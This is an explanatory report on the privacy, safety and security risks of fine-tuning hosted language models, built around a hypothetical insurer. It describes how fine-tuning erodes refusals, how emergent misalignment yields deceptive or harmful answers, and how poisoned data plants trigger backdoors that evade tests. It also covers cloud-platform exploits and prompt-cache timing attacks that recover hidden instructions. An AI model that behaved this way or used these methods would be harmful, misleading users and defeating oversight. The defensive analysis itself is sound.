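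For a base model with public weights, the customer should use the original publisher's release rather than a modified copy from an unknown account, and ask the provider to confirm that the file's hash matches the published one. A match shows that nobody changed the file after its release, but the publisher could still be dishonest, so its reputation also matters.

### What the customer and the provider owe

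The insurer, as the customer, is responsible for cleaning the documents and deciding who may use the model. It should count how often each name, phone number and email address appears across the whole file, and replace them all with placeholders, starting with the most frequent. It should also remove duplicate letters and use no more letters or training passes than it needs.

A test for leakage needs records that were left out of training as well as records that were included. The insurer could invent 200 claimants with made-up phone numbers, write a letter about each, and put only 100 of the letters in the training file. After tuning, it would give the model the opening of each letter and see which phone numbers the model produces. The letters left out matter because an extraction method can produce text that the model never saw in training. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*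 (2026) used a published method to get Llama 2 13B to produce a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, apparently from memory. The same method also produced a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training ended.

Using invented claimants also avoids confusing details from the letters with data from the base model's earlier training. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes experiments in which fine-tuning ChatGPT made it reproduce pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. If the insurer's model produced a real person's address, the insurer might not know whether it came from the letters.

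If the model outputs none of the 100 numbers, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the true leak rate for similar details is below 3%. The insurer should include some invented claimants who appear in many letters, since their details are the most likely to leak.

The provider should run the tests that need token probabilities, and report extraction results as well as an average membership score. An average can look fine even when the model reveals everything about a few people. In Noor and colleagues' experiments, one of the membership scores was barely better than chance at predicting which details would leak. *Leak It* (2026) also argues for reporting results on each document, and for checking that the model doesn't produce the same detail when given the opening of an unrelated document.

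The experiments also show why the provider must destroy the tuned model and its checkpoints along with the training files. The attackers didn't have the training file, so deleting it wouldn't have stopped them. In Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, deleting a tuned agent also deletes its model and the copy of the training data, which the product keeps for two years at most.

Deleting one person's data is harder. If a claimant asks the insurer to erase five letters, removing them from the training file doesn't change the model. The reliable fix is to retrain without those letters and destroy the old model, whether or not the law counts the model itself as personal data. The insurer could retrain a few times a year and handle such requests together.

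## Experiments in which fine-tuning changes a model's behavior

Fine-tuning changes how a model behaves, sometimes on subjects that never appear in the training file, even if the provider tested the base model thoroughly. In one experiment, fine-tuning on harmless data made a model nearly six times as likely to give a seriously harmful answer. In another, fine-tuning on 100 bad examples gave a model a hidden response that ordinary tests mostly missed.

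### Harmless data, weaker safeguards

Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning then changes the same parts of the model, either directly or through an adapter. A customer's training data, such as a file of claims letters, may contain no refusals to reinforce the earlier training.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo (through OpenAI's service) and Meta's Llama 2 7B, with one pass over Alpaca, a harmless public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they sent each model 330 harmful requests covering uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 being the most harmful. The share of answers graded 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Fine-tuning on Dolly,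 another harmless collection, had a similar but smaller effect.

Qi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning erased some of the models' safety training, or that training them to be helpful made them less likely to refuse. Safety declined more in some categories than in others, and fraud was consistently among the worst affected, which is a concern for an insurer. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally made the decline worse, so safety depends on the settings of a fine-tuning job as well as its data.

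These models are now obsolete, and there is no reason to expect the same percentages from a 2026 model. But the experiment showed that a customer can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards with data that no reviewer would object to. The insurer's base model might refuse an employee's request for a letter that misstates a claimant's right to appeal, but the provider's tests of that model can't show whether the tuned model would also refuse.

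### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave when nobody asks for anything harmful. In 2025 Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with code containing security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the tuned model, when asked about other subjects, sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. A version tuned on secure code did not, so the cause was the flawed answers rather than the coding itself. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

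The best-known figure from that work probably overstates the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions selected afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

The effect also occurs in newer models. Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* using services available to ordinary customers, fine-tuning two GPT models through OpenAI and two Qwen models through Tinker. They collected 30 answers to each of the original eight questions and had GPT-4o score them from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

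| Model | Before tuning | Tuned on secure code | Tuned on insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The GPT results are clearer evidence than the Qwen results, because both Qwen models also became much less coherent, even after training on secure code. None of the four models lost detectable accuracy on a standard test of general knowledge, so a customer who checked its tuned model only with such a test would have missed the change in behavior.

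Not every model reacts this way. Schreiber and Goldstein tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, training each version twice with different random seeds, and scored 720 sentence completions per model. Only two of the 12, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in both runs. Three others did so in only one run, including Llama 3.1 70B, which is closely related to the insurer's model. A clean test of one tuned model therefore doesn't cover the next retraining either, even if the data and settings stay the same.

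The newest measurements come from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets known to cause emergent misalignment, such as insecure code and incorrect financial advice. They tested for eight behaviors, including deception and discrimination, with 3,202 test items, and left out any item on the same subject as the training data. If $r$ is the share of answers that show a behavior, the score for that behavior is

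$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the tuned model always misbehaves. The overall average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. Llama 3.3 70B, the insurer's model, had the second-highest score, 0.306. If 10% of its answers showed some bad behavior before tuning, that score would correspond to about 38% afterwards.

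The highest and lowest scores may be misleading. Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its score may come from getting worse at everything. The adapters may have had little influence on Qwen3.8 because of its unusual design, in which case its score doesn't show that it resists bad data. A low average can also hide a high score in one category. Gemma 4 31B looks safe with 0.079 overall, but it scored 0.425 for deception.

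Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and susceptibility, while Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. The two groups used different data and tests, and neither result is a good basis for choosing a model.

The controls are reassuring for an honest customer. For 12 of the 13 data sets, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models barely changed. Ordinary claims letters are probably closer to these controls than to insecure code. But harmless content alone doesn't guarantee that a model will stay aligned. A different 2026 paper titled *Position*, on the quality of evidence in this field, reports that a model tuned on harmless aesthetic preferences gave 918 coherent answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, of which 54 (5.9%) were misaligned.

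The insurer's 40,000 old letters probably include some that wrongly denied a claim or misled the claimant. These may not be harmless, because they resemble the incorrect financial advice in the experiments much more than sound letters do. The insurer can find many of them by looking for decisions it later reversed, and it should leave them out.

### Misbehavior that standard tests miss

Bad examples usually make up a small part of a real training file, so the good ones might cancel them out. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time.

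The result changed when the prompts included an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which made them resemble the training data. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time, although the questions were still about other subjects.

The cue can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Further training on up to 10,000 good examples didn't reliably fix the problem either, because models first trained on insecure code could then pass the standard test and still misbehave when the prompt contained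 a coding cue.

This is a strong reason for the customer to run its own tests. A provider's standard questions are unlikely to look like claims correspondence, but every prompt from the insurer's drafting tool does. If the model learned bad behavior from some of the old letters, that behavior would be most likely to appear in the drafting tool.

### Poisoning with 250 documents

In a poisoning attack, someone plants bad data to create a backdoor, whereas in the experiments so far the data got in by accident or because researchers wanted to study it. The largest study of such attacks is Souly, Rando and colleagues' *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

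The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by random tokens, which were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

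Souly and colleagues added poisoned examples to fine-tuning data to make Llama 3.1 8B refuse harmful requests normally but comply when a trigger phrase followed them. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model saw, and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Without the trigger, the fine-tuned Llama models still refused harmful requests and did about as well as before on standard tests.

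The insurer has 40,000 letters, and 250 is 0.6% of them. The figure of 250 comes from the gibberish experiments and isn't a threshold for fine-tuning, where fewer examples may be enough. In 2023 Qi and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo with 100 poisoned examples and 100 refusals. The model gave seriously harmful answers to 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger, not far above the original 1.8%, and to 63.3% of those with it.

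The study didn't train models larger than 13 billion parameters from scratch, and it assumed that the attacker could change the training data. Anthropic notes that the pattern it found may not hold for more complex behaviors, such as writing vulnerable code. Further training on clean data gradually weakened some of the backdoors, but this does little to protect the insurer because fine-tuning is normally the last training its model receives.

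How serious the risk is for the insurer depends on that assumption. A stranger on the internet can't add letters to its files, but an employee could, as could a contractor who prepares the examples or anyone able to edit the file between export and upload. Using more letters wouldn't weaken the poisoning, and collecting them from more places would give an attacker more opportunities to insert poisoned ones.

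### What providers can do

Many providers screen uploads for prohibited content, largely to protect themselves, since Zhou and colleagues list customers who upload data among the attackers a service has to expect. In 2023 OpenAI's screening let through all 100 of the openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded, while GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged every one. Better screening was therefore possible even then, and providers may have improved it since. A determined attacker can still evade screening. Screening also can't help with the Alpaca problem, where the data contains nothing prohibited, and a provider has no way of knowing that a polite letter wrongly denied a claim.

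A provider can also mix refusals of harmful requests into the customer's fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 such examples to the Alpaca dataset, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo gave seriously harmful answers 19.7% of the time, compared with 31.8% without them. With 1,000 examples the rate was 22.1%. Both rates were still far above the model's 5.5% before fine-tuning.

A third approach constrains the training itself. A good example is the method that Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *SafeGrad*. At each step, ordinary training computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to fit the examples better. SafeGrad computes two: $u$ from the customer's examples, and $s$ from a small set of harmful prompts on which the model should keep behaving like the base model. If the two point in conflicting directions, meaning that their dot product is negative,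 SafeGrad removes the conflicting part of the customer's gradient:

$$u' = u - \frac{u \cdot s}{s \cdot s}\, s$$

SafeGrad then adds the safety gradient and takes the step. For example, in a model with two weights, the customer's gradient might be (3, −2) and the safety gradient (0, 1). Adding them directly gives (3, −1), which still makes the model less safe. SafeGrad first changes (3, −2) to (3, 0), then adds (0, 1) to get (3, 1). The model learns the customer's task as fast as before in the first direction and no longer loses safety in the second.

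Yi and colleagues tested this on files of 1,000 examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful. After ordinary tuning, Gemma 3 4B gave unsafe answers to 49.4% of harmful prompts on average. Mixing in safety examples reduced this to 22.8%, and SafeGrad to 4.0%. Accuracy on the customer's task, judging whether film reviews were positive, fell from 94.3% to 93.7%. SafeGrad used almost four times as much computing as ordinary tuning, measured by memory and time. A lighter version used twice as much as ordinary tuning and was less effective than the full method.

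A provider could reasonably want more evidence before adopting the correction. The tests used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and openly harmful requests without hidden triggers. On entirely harmless data the two gradients barely conflicted, so the correction would have little to remove when training on a clean file of letters. More generally, the studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed tested defenses on real commercial services less than half as often as attacks.

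A simpler way to limit misalignment is to stop training earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that most learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, they could stop training after the model had learned at least 90% of the task but before it showed significant misalignment. In a Llama 3.1 70B run, they had to stop when the model had learned 87% of the task. They couldn't get intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but training it with a much lower learning rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly 98% of the task performance.

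However, all the safe stopping points came before the end of the first pass through the data. A service that saves a checkpoint only after each complete pass, as OpenAI's does, would have saved its first checkpoint too late. The insurer should ask whether it can get earlier checkpoints, and whether anyone will test them.

### How much a clean retest proves

Suppose the insurer draws 300 prompts at random from the work its staff actually do, runs them through the tuned model, and finds no unacceptable letters. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be

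$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

or just under 5%. The insurer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of prompts. Getting the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts.

At 40,000 letters a year, 1% would allow up to 400 bad ones. That may be acceptable if an employee reads every draft, but not if the letters go out automatically.

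The calculation works only if the test prompts resemble real ones and differ from one another. The insurer would learn nothing about the model's behavior on claims letters from 300 general knowledge questions, and it would learn far less from ten rewordings each of 30 prompts than from 300 separate prompts. It should also run the test prompts through the finished drafting tool, with the usual instructions and formatting, because Dubiński and colleagues showed how much the format can matter.

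Comparing the tuned model with the base model takes more prompts when the change is small. An increase like the one Qi and colleagues found, from 5.5% to 31.8%, is obvious with 300 prompts. If fine-tuning raised a failure rate from 1% to 2%, the insurer would expect about three failures before and six after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, it would need roughly 2,300 prompts for each model.

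Random testing is unlikely to find a backdoor with a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one prompt in a million, the chance that 300 random prompts include it is 0.03%. A 95% chance of including it at least once would take about 3 million prompts. An attacker can also choose a phrase that no claimant or employee would ever type by accident, and then no number of ordinary prompts would reveal the backdoor. Researchers have methods for reconstructing triggers or finding signs of them in a model's weights, but Souly and colleagues describe defense as a complex problem still under investigation.

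The insurer is therefore more likely to stop a backdoor by controlling its fine-tuning file than by testing its model. Anthropic also says defenders have some advantage because they can inspect the data after the attacker has chosen the poisoned examples.

### What each side should answer for

The customer should be responsible for documenting where its data came from, because the provider can't know. The insurer needs a record of which system each letter came from, who wrote it and who handled the file. It should compute a hash of the file when it exports the letters and check it again just before the upload, to detect any change in between. It should also look for unusual phrases that recur across letters, and have someone read a sample from each source. These checks are inexpensive, and an outside provider couldn't do them nearly as well.

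The customer should also answer for tests of its own use, and repeat them after every retraining.

The provider should screen uploads and tell the customer what the screening looks for. It should also run safety tests on the base and tuned models with the same settings, and report the number of prompts and failures for each kind of behavior. An overall score isn't enough, as Gemma 4's result for deception shows. The tests need only modest compute, since 500-token answers to 3,000 prompts come to 1.5 million tokens, while the insurer's training job processes 60 million. These results still wouldn't rule out a backdoor that the provider had planted.

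Finally, the provider should let the insurer return within minutes to the previous version, or to the base model with good written instructions, if a newly tuned model starts producing bad letters. Keeping the previous version conflicts with the earlier advice to destroy old checkpoints. A sensible compromise is to keep one earlier version that passed its tests, protect it as carefully as the letters themselves, and delete it once the new version has passed the same tests and worked well for a few weeks. If the insurer retrained because a claimant asked for erasure, it shouldn't keep the old version and should fall back on the base model instead.

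## Flaws in Google's Vertex AI that exposed uploads and tuned models

A customer can ask its provider to guard a tuned model as carefully as the letters used to tune it, but that protection depends on default settings that few customers look at. On Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models, researchers found that the defaults let a malicious model copy the tuned models beside it. They later found that an outsider could receive and replace a model while a customer was uploading it. Google has fixed both flaws. In April 2026 it made Vertex AI part of a larger product, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, and its current documents use that name.

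The researchers work for Unit 42, a team at Palo Alto Networks, which sells cloud security products. Their reports advertise those products, so their ratings of the danger call for a little caution. But the flaws were real, and Google accepted the findings and changed its software. The change for the upload flaw is in public code.

Both flaws involve service accounts, which are accounts for programs rather than people. A program can access whatever its service account can access, no matter who started the program. Customers keep their data and models in projects, and Google creates several service accounts for each project. Google runs customers' training jobs and deployed models in separate projects that it owns, called tenant projects.

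### ModeLeak

Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, published in November 2024, describes two weaknesses. The first concerned custom jobs, in which customers run their own training code. By default, these jobs used an account that could read, change and delete everything in the project's storage and open every table in BigQuery, Google's database service. Anyone allowed to start a job could therefore write code that used this access. If the insurer had let a contractor start training jobs but kept the fraud department's letters off limits, the contractor could have used a job to read them anyway.

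The second weakness exposed tuned models. A model uploaded to Vertex AI can come with the software that runs it. Unit 42 took a harmless model, altered this software to give its researchers remote control of the machine running it, and deployed the model in a test project. An attacker could publish a model like this and wait for someone to download it.

The software ran under an account with mostly read-only permissions, which were enough to copy the files of every model deployed from the project. Unit 42 copied them all, including the adapters of tuned language models. A malicious model running alongside a customer's tuned model could therefore copy its adapter, even though Google had disabled the export button the customer would have needed to download it.

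A thief with an adapter for a public base model could run the two together and try to extract the training letters. An adapter for one of Google's closed models is less useful to a thief, who doesn't have the base model. Unit 42 showed that a malicious model could copy other models in the same project, but not that it could copy another customer's, so the danger was to customers who kept untested models and valuable ones together.

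Unit 42 says Google fixed both problems but doesn't describe how. Some of the broad access remains. Google warns in a July 2026 copy of Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* that permission to create custom jobs "effectively grants editor-level access" to services such as storage and BigQuery. Also in 2026, Unit 42 used a serving account with the same name as the earlier one to read other deployed models. The 2024 fix may have closed one route and left the account's permissions broad, or a later change may have widened them again. Customers can't tell which happened, because the account belongs to Google's tenant project.

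### The upload flaw

The flaw disclosed in June 2026 was in the software kit that customers' programs use to reach Vertex AI. When a customer uploads a model, the kit first copies it to a storage location, called a bucket, and Google's service collects it from there. According to *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026), if the customer hadn't chosen a bucket, the kit made up a name from the customer's project ID and region. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so an outsider who knew the project ID, which is often public, could work out the name and claim it first. The kit checked whether the bucket existed but not who owned it, so it sent the model to the outsider's bucket.

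The outsider then had a copy of the model and could replace the original. Google's service collected the file about 2.5 seconds after the upload, so the outsider needed an automated program to replace it in time. The customer saw nothing unusual and deployed the outsider's model.

The file format made this worse because Python programs commonly save models with a tool called pickle, whose files can contain instructions as well as data. A program that opens such a file runs those instructions before it can check what it has loaded. In Hadad's test, the replacement model ran the attacker's code on Google's machine and sent out the serving account's credentials. Hadad could use these to read other models deployed from the same project, including one with all its trained weights, and to list the names of the customer's database tables.

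The attack worked only if the default bucket didn't exist yet and the customer hadn't specified another. A customer who was new to a region and followed the standard instructions could easily meet both conditions. The insurer would have been exposed if it had tuned a model elsewhere and uploaded it to Vertex AI, or if its analysts had uploaded a small fraud-scoring model to the same project. Tuning a model that Google already hosts wouldn't have exposed it, because that doesn't involve uploading a model.

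Unit 42 reported the flaw on March 5, 2026, and Google gave it the highest severity rating. On March 31 Google added random characters to the bucket name so that outsiders couldn't guess it. On April 15, 41 days after the report, Google completed the fix by adding the missing ownership check in version 1.148.0 of the kit. The complete fix protects only customers who install the new version, because the kit runs on their machines.

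Google had already made a similar mistake in Vertex AI Experiments, another part of the kit. In February 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* reported that predictable bucket names there could let an outsider steal or poison models. Google fixed that problem in version 1.133.0, but the upload code still had a similar flaw in 1.139.0. After any fix, a customer can fairly ask whether the provider searched the rest of its code for the same mistake. Bulletins alone aren't enough, since Google's page doesn't list the upload flaw, even though customers had to update the kit to be safe from it.

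Nobody has reported a real attack that used either flaw. Unit 42 saw none involving the upload flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026), and Unit 42's ModeLeak report describes only the company's own tests. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place, and a victim that doesn't log reads might never discover the theft.

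### Default permissions for agents

In March 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* reported a similar problem with agents on Vertex AI, where an agent's default account could read everything in the customer's storage in the same project. If the insurer had built an agent to answer questions about claim status and kept its training letters in that project, anyone who took control of the agent could have read all 40,000 letters, even though the agent never needed them.

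Google responded by describing these accounts more fully in its documentation. It also advised customers to replace the default account with one they manage themselves and to give that account only the access the agent needs.

Another security company, XM Cyber, had reached similar conclusions in January. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) showed that a user with view-only rights could take over a machine in one Vertex AI service and use the machine's account to read and change stored data. Google replied that the service was "working as intended." Broad default permissions are useful because they let a new customer's jobs run with little setup. But a customer who gives an employee view-only rights reasonably expects that the employee can't change anything, and a warning deep in a reference page doesn't solve that problem.

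Customer-managed accounts help but leave some gaps. Google Cloud lets customers attach their own account to a custom training job or to a custom-trained model that serves answers. The insurer could give a training job access to only one bucket of cleaned letters. However, jobs that process requests in batches still use Google's default account to reach storage and BigQuery. Customers also can't narrow the default serving account's permissions and can only replace the account.

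Google now lets customers give each agent a separate identity, as Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes. By default, this identity can reach the agent's own logs, sessions and memories but not the whole project's storage. Stolen credentials normally don't work outside the agent's environment, which would have made Unit 42's attack much harder. The customer has to select this option when creating the agent, so the insurer should check which identity each of its existing agents uses.

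### What a signature on a model proves

A signature lets the recipient of a model detect a swap like the one in the upload flaw. A model usually consists of several files, such as the weights, the settings and the tokenizer. The producer computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a secret key. The recipient checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. If anyone has changed even one weight, the hashes won't match.

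NVIDIA signs each version of its published models this way. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents the format NVIDIA uses as an industry effort. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the format, has also worked with Google's model-sharing site Kaggle to adopt it.

A signed statement can cover a model's origin as well as its integrity. For the insurer's adapter, the provider could sign a statement listing the hashes of the base model, the training file and the finished adapter. The insurer could compare the training file's hash with the one it computed before the upload. The signature would prove that the provider made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, so the provider couldn't later deny having made it. It wouldn't prove that the statement is true.

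Signing also doesn't in itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, as CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) acknowledges. If someone had planted a backdoor in the insurer's letters, the provider would sign the resulting adapter in good faith, and it would pass every later signature check. The producer can add test results to the signed statement, but the recipient still has to trust whoever ran the tests.

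A fully fine-tuned model needs a new signature. With an adapter, the base model's signature remains valid but covers only the base model, so a provider that shows the insurer a signed copy of Llama 3.3 70B has proved nothing about the adapter.

In the upload flaw, the outsider replaced the model after the customer had sent it, so a check before the upload would have found nothing wrong. CoSAI recommends checking again just before the model loads. The customer also needs a list of signers it trusts, because an attacker can sign a malicious model too.

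### Which precautions would have worked

No single precaution would have dealt with both flaws completely.

| Precaution | Malicious model in ModeLeak | Upload flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Customer names its own bucket | No effect | Prevents the attack |
| Serving account can read only its own model | Protects the other models | Protects the other models, but the swap still works |
| File format that can't contain code | Little effect, because the code was in the accompanying software | Stops the attacker's code, but not altered weights |
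| Service checks for a trusted signature before loading | Blocks the model if the check includes its software | Blocks the swapped model, but the attacker keeps the copy |
| Customer tests outside models in a separate project | Protects the tuned models | Little effect |
| Provider logs every read of a model | Reveals the theft afterwards | Reveals any theft of other models |

The provider should set narrow default permissions and check who owns a bucket before sending anything to it. It should also prefer file formats such as Safetensors, which store a model's numbers without any code to run, and check signatures when it loads a model. Even a small customer can reasonably demand these measures, because the provider can build them once for everyone without exposing anyone else's data.

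Google's customers can see which agents and users opened a resource if they turn on logging, but their logs may not cover the copying in ModeLeak, which took place in Google's tenant project. The insurer should therefore ask for a list of every place that holds a copy of its adapter, including the serving machines, and a record of every account that has read each copy. An auditor could check a sample of this record against the provider's internal logs.

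The customer has to name its own storage bucket, keep the software development kit up to date, replace default accounts with ones that have fewer permissions, and vet any model it gets from outside. Vetting is difficult because, as Google (2025) points out, nobody can tell what a model will do by inspecting its weights, and some models also come with code. The insurer should take outside models only from publishers it trusts, reject pickle files, and examine any accompanying code as it would any other untrusted program.

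Unit 42 also recommends giving very few people permission to deploy models in a project that contains sensitive ones. The insurer could keep its tuned model in a separate project, where only two or three named employees can deploy models and nobody tests downloaded models.

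## Leaks between customers at Cloudflare and Fireworks AI in 2026

Keeping a tuned model in its own project protects it from the customer's other models, but doesn't protect the customer from strangers whose requests run on the same chips, or from a break-in at a company that handles its data. Both problems occurred in the autumn of 2026. At Cloudflare, a hosted model gave some customers text from other customers' requests. At Fireworks AI, which both runs and fine-tunes models, criminals accessed customers' data in two attacks, including data from people who had never dealt with Fireworks.

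### How 155 answers came to contain other customers' text

Cloudflare sells access to open-weight models through a service called Workers AI. Between August 27 and September 9, 155 answers from one of these models, GLM-5.3, contained data from other customers' requests. In *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026), Cloudflare traces the leak to a wrong setting and a bug in SGLang, the open-source program that served the model. All 155 were answers to prompts of more than 681,280 tokens, according to Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026), which quotes Cloudflare's report at length.

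The leaked data came from the KV cache. When a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To work out the next token, a layer computes a third list for the newest token, the query $q$, compares it with all the keys, and mixes the values according to how well their keys match:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

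Here the rows of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values so far, $d$ is the length of a key, and softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. Earlier keys and values don't change as the answer grows, so the server stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them for every token. The formula has no term for whose prompt the numbers came from, so if $K$ and $V$ contain someone else's data, the model processes it as part of the conversation.

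The cache takes up a lot of memory. For a model built like the insurer's Llama 3.3 70B, it takes about 330,000 bytes per token at 16-bit precision, so one 500-token letter needs around 160 megabytes. A prompt of a million tokens needs more than four 80-gigabyte chips can hold. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* (2026), posted on August 3, described serving large models as "fighting for GPU memory" and explained how the company compressed caches and added integrity checks. The leak began 24 days later, so Cloudflare was clearly thinking about the problem beforehand.

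Servers normally save time by not erasing this memory between requests. They divide it into pages, assign some to each request, and let the next request write over them. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* that this is common practice. It is safe as long as each request reads only the pages it has already filled.

Cloudflare broke that condition by accident. It ran GLM-5.3 on two groups of machines. The first group read the prompt and filled the cache, and the second received the cache and wrote the answer. The model accepted prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the first group had room for only 681,280. Cloudflare knew about the gap before launch but assumed that SGLang would reject longer prompts with an error.

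SGLang marked them as rejected but also replaced each one with a single-token placeholder. A later step checked only whether the request had finished, so the placeholder went on to the second group. The first group had filled only one page of the cache, but the second read every page set aside for the full prompt. The other pages still held data from earlier requests. The customer received a fluent answer with status code 200, which indicates success.

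A customer could receive another customer's data only by sending a prompt as long as 1,363 of the insurer's letters combined, but the data could come from any customer that had used the same model shortly beforehand. An insurer that never sent more than a page could therefore have had its data leaked, and no testing with its own letters would have revealed the fault.

### Tests that read the answers

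Before launch, Cloudflare tested status codes, speed and whether answers streamed properly, but did not compare the content of answers with their prompts. The leaking answers would have passed all of these tests.

A better test would send prompts full of random strings from one account, then send prompts from a second account and search the answers for those strings. The second set would include prompts just below, at and just above every limit in the system, as well as requests cancelled halfway. One prompt of 700,000 tokens might have exposed this fault. Once Cloudflare had a report, it reproduced the leak within 25 minutes.

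Another SGLang user had publicly reported the bug earlier, on July 6, but described the result as nonsense output, not as a leak. Because a leak can look like an ordinary error, the insurer's staff should save any draft that mentions an unknown person and note the time before trying again. The insurer can then search its training letters for the name. If it isn't there, the name may have come from the base model's training data or another customer's request, or the model may have made it up. Only the provider can check whether it came from another customer's request.

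Even a good content test would miss some faults. Cornelißen reports that the SGLang team found related problems in default settings going back to early 2025. If a request stops while the first group of machines is still sending its cache, the late data can land in pages that now belong to another request. This depends on split-second timing, so a tester could easily miss it, as with a backdoor with a rare trigger.

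For rare faults like this, a safeguard that runs all the time is better than a test. SGLang has an optional checksum that lets the receiving machines confirm that the cache arrived intact. It is off by default because it slows the system, and it doesn't yet work with every type of model. A customer whose provider uses SGLang across separate groups of machines can ask whether the checksum is on, and whether the provider runs version 0.5.22 or later, as Cloudflare recommends.

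Other shared systems have failed in similar ways. In September 2026, Cloudflare (2026) disclosed that its Containers service, which runs customers' programs, could expose data left on disks by earlier users. Outside researchers found that flaw too. A year earlier, Google Cloud discovered that Vertex AI had sent some answers from third-party models to the wrong recipients. These cases don't establish how often isolation fails, because only faults that someone found and disclosed are on record. But they show that large, experienced providers get isolation wrong, so a bare statement that "customer data is logically separated" shouldn't satisfy a customer.

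### Leaks through response times

Shared caches can also leak when everything works as designed. Many prompts start with the same text, such as an application's standing instructions. Servers often keep the cache for that text and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way, so the answer starts sooner. If customers share these caches, one customer can guess how another's prompt begins, send the guess and time the response. A quick response suggests that somebody sent the same text recently.

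The blog post *Prompt Cache as Covert Channel* (tianpan.co, 2026) summarizes research that found caches shared between organizations at seven commercial providers. It also describes an attack that recovered applications' hidden instructions one token at a time with 92.3% accuracy. The attack needed 234 queries per token on average, or about 47,000 for a 200-token instruction, and a provider that monitored its traffic could notice that many. An audit of public services also found caching that contradicted the providers' own documentation, so documentation alone is not enough to establish whether a provider shares caches between customers.

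That audit dates from 2024, so its count may not describe providers today. Researchers have since proposed defenses. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that detects sensitive parts of a cache and stops other customers' requests from reusing them, while still sharing the rest. It protects only what its detector recognizes as sensitive. A simpler defense is to reuse a cache only within one customer's account, which gives up some speed but doesn't require identifying sensitive text.

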